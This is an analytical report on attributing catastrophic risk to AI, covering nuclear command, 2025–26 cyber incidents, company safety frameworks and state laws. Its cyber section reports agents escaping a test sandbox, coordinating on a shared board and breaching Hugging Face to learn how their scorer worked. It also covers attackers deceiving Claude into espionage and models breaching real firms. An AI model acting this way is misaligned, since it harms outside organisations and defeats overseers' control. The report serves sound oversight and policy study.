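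Governments give up little by making these promises, since leaders have rarely wanted to hand over the launch decision. The promises could still matter if a government came to fear a surprise attack as the Soviet Union did. But they would not have prevented the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when people were in control but machines misinformed them. France and Britain go further by promising human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions. That could cover early warning and decision support, although having a person merely approve an AI summary might satisfy it.

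In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against it. The United States voted no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Most of these governments had already accepted human control of the launch decision, so they probably objected to outside rules or to the resolution's wider scope. The resolution is not legally binding, but it put the subject on the agenda of the session that opened in September 2026.

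Someone who attributes the danger to haste would want to give leaders more time. A government could decide not to retaliate until nuclear explosions had confirmed an attack, and rely on submarines that would survive it. AI might help by analysing the warning faster, but only if leaders used the minutes saved to think and the armed forces did not plan for a quicker response instead. Geist and Lohn suggest that rivals could also agree not to base certain weapons close to each other's mobile launchers. That would make a surprise attack harder and reduce the pressure to fire early, without limiting AI.

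Taking weapons off alert would guard against false alarms whatever their source. If crews needed a day to put warheads back on missiles, they would have time to discover that a faulty chip, a cloud in the sky or an AI model had caused the warning. The main objection is that a country returning its weapons to alert in a crisis might seem to be preparing an attack, so its rival might rush to do the same. Keeping some weapons ready on submarines would reduce that pressure, but those weapons would still need protection against a mistaken order. If a crisis lasted for weeks, both sides might already have their weapons back on alert when an AI system recommended using them.

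## Cyberattacks by AI agents in 2025 and 2026

AI agents, which are AI models that can operate software and carry out a task over many steps, have already broken into real organisations. The debate about AI's share of cyber risk can therefore draw on these events as well as trials and simulations. In 2025 spies used an agent against companies and government agencies. In 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests, although nobody had told them to attack those organisations. None of these events was a catastrophe, but the companies kept records of what the models did, so it is possible to investigate who set the goal, whether ordinary tools could have done the work, and what else had to go wrong.

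### What 80 to 90% of the work means

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic says the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

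People chose the targets. They told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive tests, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote attack code and sorted the stolen data. People decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, when to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take.

Anthropic based its figure on the pace, number and pattern of the requests, but an AI's share of the work depends heavily on how one measures it. In one of the company's examples, Claude works for one to four hours, and a person then spends two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Claude's share is between 86% and 99% if measured by time, but close to zero if measured by decisions to escalate. Counting requests raises the machine's share even further, as it would for an ordinary network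 scanner, which performs thousands of operations for every command its user types.

Outside experts doubted the figure, partly because only Anthropic could see the records. It published no addresses, file fingerprints or other technical traces that would let defenders confirm the attack or look for it in their own systems. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers were not doing anything new. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, asked why the model cooperated so much more with the attackers than with other users. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to stress Claude's abilities, since the company recommends AI to defenders. But the company itself reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools.

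Even if the 80 to 90% figure is right, it is AI's share of the labour, not an attributable fraction. A well-funded state group could probably have broken into some of these organisations without AI. If it could have attacked only 10 of the 30 without AI, with the same success rate, AI would account for two-thirds of the expected break-ins, whether it did half of the work or nearly all of it. The fraction would be lower if the group could easily have hired more hackers. For a group with no skilled hackers, it could be close to 100%, so Anthropic's warning that less experienced groups may now manage such attacks matters more than the 80 to 90% figure.

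### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to use a given weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

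OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cyber safeguards off.

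OpenAI set the task, but no person chose Hugging Face as a target, and the agents were instructed to use only the weakness they had been given. Many of the tasks were impossible. The agents soon worked out how to forge the flags, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for ready-made solutions. In either case, the agents wanted a better score, but the attack could not have improved it because OpenAI's scorer never checked how they had obtained the flags.

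Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That describes the motive fairly, but many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One held back until another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as authorisation. A few refused to take part.

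The attack would not have happened without the models, since no person was planning it, but the models were not the only necessary cause. Ordinary attack software would not have done it, because it does not pick a new victim when its task proves impossible. A skilled human hacker might have found the same openings, which included unknown software flaws and passwords that users had left exposed online.

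The impossible tasks were probably another cause. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 22% made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. If the unsolved tasks had come up only as often as the rest, agents would have discussed about 91% fewer tasks. This attributable fraction applies to discussion on the board, not to the attack itself, and it assumes that the unsolved tasks did not differ in some other way that affected how often agents discussed them.

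OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with a commercial product's software and instructions. By that measure, the missing safeguards account for over 99% of the risk. OpenAI also says that its late-August monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but by then it had used lessons from the incident to improve the system's detection of such behaviour. METR did not check these claims, because the safeguards were outside the scope of its investigation.

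People had several chances to intervene. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

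Each of these causes could have a fraction near 100%, just as tobacco and alcohol can each account for most of the same cancers. So the staff who let the tests continue are still at fault even though the models were necessary, and their mistakes don't make the models safe. OpenAI can change both how it trains its models and the environment it tests them in. Hugging Face could fix only the flaws in its own software, but doing so would also protect it from human hackers.

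METR's outside investigators had six days on site and many transcripts that ran to millions of words, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of them. The same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its account of some of the evidence was misleading.

### Tests aimed at real companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records of more than 141,000 test runs, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases found in that search, in which a Claude model reached the internet while working with a test environment run by another company and then broke into a real organisation. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and reports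 that all three wrongly believed they were still in a simulation.

In these tests, people had set hacking as the goal, and the models pursued it against real targets. The break-ins needed both the models and the misconfigured tests. An ordinary automated attack program might have caused some of the same harm if given access to the wrong network. A human tester with the same faulty setup might have done so too, although a careful one might have noticed that the target was real. Correct isolation would therefore have been a more reliable remedy than training the models to respect limits, which helps less if a model doesn't know that it has crossed one.

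Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. That rate probably understates the danger of the faulty setup, because it includes runs in which the model could not reach the internet. A security team needs the rate among runs with internet access.

Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although another company ran the test environment. This approach makes sense when harm occurs only if several parties all fail, because any one of them can prevent it by fixing its own part. A court awarding damages would still have to decide how much each company should pay.

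### Subtracting a world without AI

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to estimate how much AI adds to cyber risk over a year, which a few incidents cannot show. They cover nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they estimate the yearly damage with and without AI and take the difference as the marginal risk.

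The model represents each attack as a Bayesian network, a set of quantities linked by arrows that show which depend on which. Each quantity has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The steps of the attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In the model, an attempt succeeds only if every step does.

One of the nine scenarios is ransomware against small businesses. A criminal group gets in through a flaw in a program that is exposed to the internet, then encrypts the victim's data and threatens to publish it. Some invented figures show how the calculation works:

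| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance of getting in | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of then running harmful code | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then spreading through the network | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of then encrypting the data | 80% | 80% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected damage each year | $24 million | $72 million |

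Without AI, 6% of 2,000 attempts succeed, while with AI, 9.6% of 3,000 attempts succeed and each success does more damage. The marginal risk is $48 million a year and the attributable fraction is 67%. The total risk triples because the increases multiply, even though no line in the table rises by more than a third. Murray and colleagues likewise find that no single factor dominates across their scenarios.

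The column with AI is hard to fill in. Murray and colleagues link each quantity to tasks from the benchmarks Cybench, which tests models on hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which tests them on real software flaws. For the ransomware scenario, they might ask an expert how often a group would break in if its AI could solve a particular task. Nine security experts gave estimates for one scenario, discussed their disagreements and revised their answers. Language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates on a larger scale, and their estimates of AI uplift tended to be lower than the human experts'. A computer then repeatedly draws values from all the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

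In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models available at the time raised the risk. But Murray and colleagues chose scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so the nine are not a fair sample of cyberattacks. They also assume that attackers can use a model's full abilities, unhindered by safeguards. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

The baseline will also become harder to estimate. The study relies mostly on data from roughly the two or three years before it, when few attackers made much use of AI. New statistics will increasingly include attackers who do, and the old ones reflect defences that companies have since changed. After a few more years, any estimate of a baseline without AI may therefore be largely guesswork.

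### Why loss of control has no such baseline

In their general account of the method, Murray and colleagues also aim to cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help much there, because a world without AI has no AI systems that could escape control. The baseline is zero by definition, so the marginal risk equals the total risk and the attributable fraction is 100%, whether the danger is large or small.

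The model also requires an estimate of the number of attackers. Analysts can use past cases to estimate how many ransomware groups exist and how many attacks they attempt each year, but they have no comparable record for AI systems that set themselves a harmful goal. The number of potential AI attackers can also jump from zero to thousands when a company starts a new test.

One way to get a baseline is to define the harm by its outcome. People were trying to break into companies like Hugging Face long before AI agents did, so "an intruder runs code on Hugging Face's servers" would happen at some rate without AI. This comparison makes sense for Hugging Face, which suffers the same damage whoever the intruder is. It is less useful to OpenAI, whose problem was that its own agents did something it had not asked for. The comparison also fails for the most extreme outcome, in which people permanently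 lose the ability to correct or shut down AI systems, because that cannot happen without AI.

Developers can instead compare a model with an earlier model, or with itself under stronger safeguards, as OpenAI did when it found the hundredfold drop. This measures the effect of something the developer can change, but it doesn't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If agents attacked outside systems in 10% of runs without safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.1%, which is still 20 attacks in 20,000 runs.

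Human security testers might provide another comparison, since they too sometimes exceed what a client has authorised. If an agent did so less often than the people it replaced, a client might reasonably prefer the agent. But the comparison covers only ordinary overreach, because human testers do not recruit hundreds of colleagues from unrelated jobs to attack a third company over a weekend.

### What counts as an AI incident

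Incident registers record events in which AI played some part, without subtracting a baseline. Their definitions set how large that part must be. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm, such as injury or the disruption of critical infrastructure. It has a separate category for events that could plausibly lead to such harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, requires only that an AI system be "implicated" in an alleged harm or near harm.

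The OECD's definition requires some causal link between the AI and the harm, but the word "indirectly" leaves open how strong that link must be. Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a phishing email that would have fooled the victim anyway. The event fits the database's definition because the AI is implicated. Under the but-for test, the AI did not lead to the harm, since the harm would have happened without it. The OECD's definition does not mention this test, so it is unclear whether the event fits.

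*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's online incident monitor, attributes the three break-ins to a "malfunction" of the models due to misconfigured test environments. The entry does not represent the OECD's official views. The word "malfunction" can shift the blame to the models, although they were doing what their testers had asked and the fault was in the environment. Anthropic mainly needed to repair its tests, but a reader who saw only that label might conclude that it needed to repair Claude.

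The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks compiled from published lists, sorts causes in more detail. It records whether a human or an AI caused the harm (entity), whether the outcome was expected (intent), and whether the harm arose before or after deployment (timing). Each category also has an "other" option for unclear cases. The three events are hard to place:

| Event | Entity | Intent | Timing |
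|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Human for the targets, AI for most of the tactical work | Intentional | After deployment |
| Hugging Face | AI | Intentional for the agents, unintentional for OpenAI | Before deployment for the research model, after it for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic's tests | AI, or the people who configured the tests | Unintentional, since the models did not know the systems were real | Depends on whether Anthropic had released the model |

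Someone counting how often AI systems deliberately cause harm could include one of these events or none, depending on whose intention they recorded for the Hugging Face case. A register could avoid this choice by listing every known necessary cause, with a separate entry for each person, company or model that contributed.

Even a complete list of causes would not show how often incidents occur. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody knows how many runs those 44 came from, or how many incidents went unnoticed. Anthropic's first break-in happened in April, but the company did not discover it until July. Until then, no register could have listed it, and a legal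 duty to report incidents would not have helped.

METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data. With that access, they could apply the but-for test directly. An investigator could repeat the Hugging Face evaluation in a sealed copy of the environment with an older model, then with solvable tasks, then with the missing safeguards switched on, and see whether the agents still tried to attack in each version.

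## Company safety frameworks: risk compared with what baseline?

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they will test their models for and the protections they will add if a model becomes too capable. Increasingly, the companies count only the risk that a model adds to some baseline. A company may find that its new model adds a large risk compared with the tools people had in 2021, but almost none compared with the models its rivals already sell.

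### From open weights to company policy

Marginal risk became a common idea in AI policy through an argument about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In 2023 Anjali Gopal and colleagues gave people at a hackathon a version of Meta's Llama 2 that no longer refused dangerous requests. Some participants collected nearly all the key information for obtaining the 1918 flu virus. Critics objected that the hackathon had no comparison group using only a search engine, so nobody could tell how much the model had added.

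Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this kind of objection into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst first describes the threat, then the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add, asks how hard it would be to defend against, and lists the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that most existing studies skipped some of these steps. In their examples, the marginal risk was low for finding software flaws automatically, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

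The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, adopted the idea in its July 2024 report on open-weight models. It advised the government to monitor these models but not yet restrict them. It reasoned that rules for open models should not be stricter than rules for alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. But it added that releasing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems exist. Later company policies rely heavily on the comparison with alternatives and much less on this caveat.

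### The tests the companies wrote

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a GovAI policy brief, examines the frameworks of 13 organisations. At least six refer, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk from competitors' models. The table gives their wording as of October 2025.

| Company | Wording | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | "uniquely enable" | A world without this particular model |
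| OpenAI | "net new" | Tools available in, for example, 2021 |
| Microsoft | "marginal capability uplift" | Other tools and information, including current open-weight models |
| Amazon | "material 'uplift'" | Public research and existing tools, which might include other models |
| Anthropic | increase in risk "attributable to us" | The risk when another developer has passed the same threshold with weaker safeguards |
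| Google DeepMind | capabilities not "meaningfully different" | Public models with weaker security |

Meta's test is the hardest for a model to meet. A model reaches the company's critical level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model", which is the but-for test applied to a single product. If two companies sold models that could each help a beginner make a virus, neither model would be necessary for the scenario, so on a literal reading neither would be critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

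OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses "net new" to decide which dangers to track. OpenAI says that Meta's framework, which has its own "net new" criterion, partly informed its list. An outcome is net new if, with existing tools but without frontier AI, people could not bring it about, or could do so only on a smaller scale, at greater cost, or with more capable people. For example, a model that allowed someone with basic training to make a known pathogen would create a net new risk even if a state laboratory could have made that pathogen in 2021. Both models in the earlier example would therefore count.

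The danger must also be plausible, measurable, severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not fit these criteria and because many of its problems need solutions from society as a whole. It also stopped tracking nuclear weapons as closely as biological ones, noting that building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the subject without access to secret information. The company thus relies partly on the people who guard fissile material to prevent nuclear risk.

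OpenAI uses more than one baseline. Its "High" threshold for biology compares a beginner who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is its own researchers' productivity in 2024. When OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A model can therefore cross the biology threshold and still need fewer safeguards because another company's model has crossed it too.

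In 2023, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, the company could loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

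Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. A rival's progress can now be a reason for Anthropic not to pause, whereas under the earlier clause a rival's carelessness could lead it to weaken its safeguards.

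Google DeepMind moved slightly the other way. In February 2025 it said that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but still argued that certain protections do society little good unless the whole industry applies them.

### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it meets new legal requirements, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" that framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company used the framework to rate its Astra model "Critical"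 for cybersecurity, meaning that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, describes further changes. The company now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access.

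These measures address a danger for which comparison with competitors makes little sense. A terrorist who can't get help from one company's model may turn to another's, so the second model can make the first one's safeguards less useful. But when OpenAI's agents attack another company during a test, OpenAI could have prevented the attack by containing them, however weak its rivals' safeguards were.

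The Critical rating for cybersecurity doesn't depend on a baseline either. It describes what a model can do, so another company's equally capable model would also qualify. However, the April 2025 framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards at both the High and Critical levels if another developer releases a model at that level without comparable protections.

### How small increases accumulate

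*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which they used. A pre-AI baseline also needs a specific date, because one set in 2023 could include GPT-4, which came out that March, while OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT.

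A post-AI baseline moves with every release, so each new model can look safe while the total risk keeps rising. Suppose the yearly risk of some catastrophe is 0.3% without AI, and each release adds a tenth to the risk left by the last. After ten releases the risk has been multiplied by 1.1 ten times, which is about 2.6:

| Releases so far | Yearly risk | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the pre-AI baseline | Share attributable to AI |
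|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.48% | 10% | 61% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.78% | 10% | 159% | 61% |

A company that accepts any increase of up to 10% over its previous model would approve all ten models. One that accepts an increase of up to 50% over the pre-AI baseline would reject the fifth. The absolute increases also grow, from 0.03 percentage points for the first release to 0.07 for the tenth. A limit on each release would also reward companies for taking smaller steps. A developer whose next model would raise the risk by 21% could release an intermediate version first and describe each as a 10% increase.

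The ten releases could come from different companies. If five companies each released two such models in a year, the risk would reach 0.78% by the end of it, and each company could truthfully report that neither of its models had raised the risk by more than a tenth.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI with the developer Z.AI, recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. This moving baseline saves effort on models that add little. But it is not enough on its own, because an open model with the same abilities would need less and less testing as the best closed models improve.

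The framework partly corrects for this. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up across releases, and they recommend suspending any release that crosses a fixed "red line", such as one for biological threats. They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Even if the two models have equal abilities, releasing the open one could add a lot of risk if the closed one refuses to help with a virus and users can remove the open one's refusals.

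### Two models, neither with a marginal risk

The accumulation example assumes that every release adds some risk. If companies release near-copies of each other's models, the later releases may add none, and marginal risk then fails as a measure, as it did for the ten people who each published GPT-2.

Suppose there are two equally dangerous models, and the yearly risk is 0.3% without them and 0.7% with one or both. Each model's marginal risk is zero if the other is already present, but together they add 0.4 percentage points.

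Each company can therefore correctly say that strengthening its own model's safeguards alone would achieve nothing. To lower the risk, they would have to act together, or each promise to strengthen its safeguards if the other did.

Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who is exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two would be enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Some courts would hold every mine liable, although precautions at just one mine would not have saved the worker. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies might face similar claims, especially if they had recognised a danger, protected against it, and then weakened the protection because a competitor did.

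### When would lower safeguards leave the risk unchanged?

Anthropic and OpenAI have given reasons for such provisions. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic argued that weakening its own safeguards would add little risk if another developer's model was already as dangerous. OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected model limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

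Neither company is likely to have all the information it would need. It would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. In May 2025 Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it knows much less about other companies' models. Developers may also keep some safeguards secret, so a rival's model can look less protected than it is.

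OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the rival would prevent a race to the bottom if everyone measured safeguards accurately. Suppose instead that two companies each block 90% of dangerous requests, each underestimates the other's rate by 10 percentage points, and each is content to stay 5 points ahead. The first company thinks the second blocks 80%, so it lowers its own rate to 85%. The second then thinks the first blocks 75%, so it lowers its rate to 80%. The first now thinks the second blocks 70% and goes down to 75%, and throughout, each company believes it is the more careful one.

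Even with perfect information, the total stays the same only under certain conditions. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three:

- Attackers know about the riskier model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using two risky models together.

The first condition could easily fail. Imagine 100 would-be attackers, of whom 30 know of an obscure model that will help them and 70 know only a famous one, which refuses. If the famous model's developer lowers its safeguards to match the obscure model's, all 100 can get help, up from 30. Switching may also be hard if the riskier model is an open one that needs expensive hardware. And if one model is better at planning an experiment and the other at finding faults in it, an attacker may do more with both than with either alone.

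The argument for matching a rival is even less likely to apply to accidents. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users, so a second such chatbot puts more people at risk. A second model can also raise the risk of loss of control. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. Escaped systems might also help each other. The argument is therefore strongest for attackers who can freely choose among equivalent models, and it should not excuse weaker protection against anything else.

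### The case for marginal risk

Measuring marginal risk can be justified without appealing to the need to match competitors, because marginal risk is often the only quantity that anyone can measure. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about organisations that replace an existing process with an AI system. They may be unable to establish the right answers for either system, because the outcomes come too late or would cost too much to check, but they can still compare the two.

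The same is true of catastrophes. Nobody knows how many people would like to cause an epidemic. But if a model doubles each one's chance of success and changes nothing else, the expected number of successful attacks also doubles, whether ten people try or a thousand. An uplift trial can estimate that ratio without estimating the number of attackers. But it can't show whether the added risk is acceptable, because doubling the chances of a thousand people adds a hundred times as many expected attacks as doubling the chances of ten.

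Marginal risk would matter even if absolute risk were easy to measure, because a company deciding on its own whether to block a question should consider what difference the block would make. Blocking an answer that is in every textbook inconveniences students without preventing misuse. Safeguards also cost money and delay releases, and a company that spends heavily on useless ones has less to spend on protections that work.

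Measuring a model's risk against what is already available is sound as long as the company's decision doesn't affect that baseline. A company's safeguards don't change what a textbook contains, but competitors respond to them. If a company lowers its safeguards to match one rival, a third company has a reason to do the same. A competitor's model is therefore a much worse baseline than a search engine, even when both would give an attacker the same help today.

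Other industries also compare new products with existing ones. A principle in European transport regulation requires new systems to be at least as safe overall as the best existing systems. This baseline tends to make transport safer, whereas a post-AI baseline tends to let standards fall because it includes the most dangerous models available. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

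### Fixed baselines, absolute limits and industry totals

The simplest remedy is for developers to choose a fixed baseline and publish it. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which type of baseline they use. A developer could also report the increase in risk against both baselines. In the example with ten releases, it would report that its latest model had raised the risk by 10% over the previous one, and that all ten models together had raised it by 159%. The company could use the first figure when deciding whether to release the model, while the second would let everyone else see the total increase.

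As with cyberattacks, a baseline without AI becomes harder to estimate over time. Under a fixed baseline, a company may also have to put costly safeguards on a model weaker than ones people downloaded years ago. Those safeguards might do little good, but the fixed baseline would at least show that the older models had created a problem somebody needs to address.

An absolute limit sets the highest acceptable total risk, whatever others do. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of plant operation, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

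AI companies are far from having such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Companies lack precise limits partly because estimates of AI risk are too poor to support them. A company that had to stay below a number would also be tempted to produce a low estimate. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that new AI safety practices may undermine established methods of managing risk.

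A limit for each company would not control the total either. If ten companies each kept the risk from their own models to 0.1% a year, the total could be close to 1% a year. An industry-wide limit would solve this, but somebody would have to add up the risks. Competing companies have little reason to share the information, though a regulator could require them to.

The regulator would then have to decide which companies may add risk up to the limit. If the first few companies reach it, a latecomer whose model duplicates theirs adds no risk, but refusing the latecomer permission would protect the companies that created the danger. Approving the latecomer because it adds no risk would mean using a post-AI baseline again. The regulator could avoid both results by requiring every company with an equally dangerous model to strengthen its safeguards at the same time. That would not work for open-weight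 models, because nobody can recall them. Any risk they add would count against the limit for as long as people can use them to do harm.

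## Laws that define when AI has caused a catastrophe

Company safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish and follow them. The laws also define which dangers a framework must cover, and all three include catastrophes to which an AI model would "materially contribute", which is probably a looser standard than the but-for test. None of the laws requires developers to compensate victims, so courts would have to use older rules to decide who pays after a catastrophe. Some scholars would rather copy nuclear law, which specifies in advance who pays.

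### What the states enacted

The California Legislature's first attempt at such a law, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, covered "critical harms" that a large model "caused or materially enabled", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm. If a violation led to deaths or damage, the state could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care that harms resulting from a model's actions could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings.

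A year later he signed SB 53, which the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature* calls a weaker sequel. The bill's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

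New York began with a stricter causal test. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, a developer was responsible for harm inflicted by another person only if its own activities were a "substantial factor", the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the substantial-factor test and adopts California's definition almost word for word.

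The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses the same definition and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Governor J. B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

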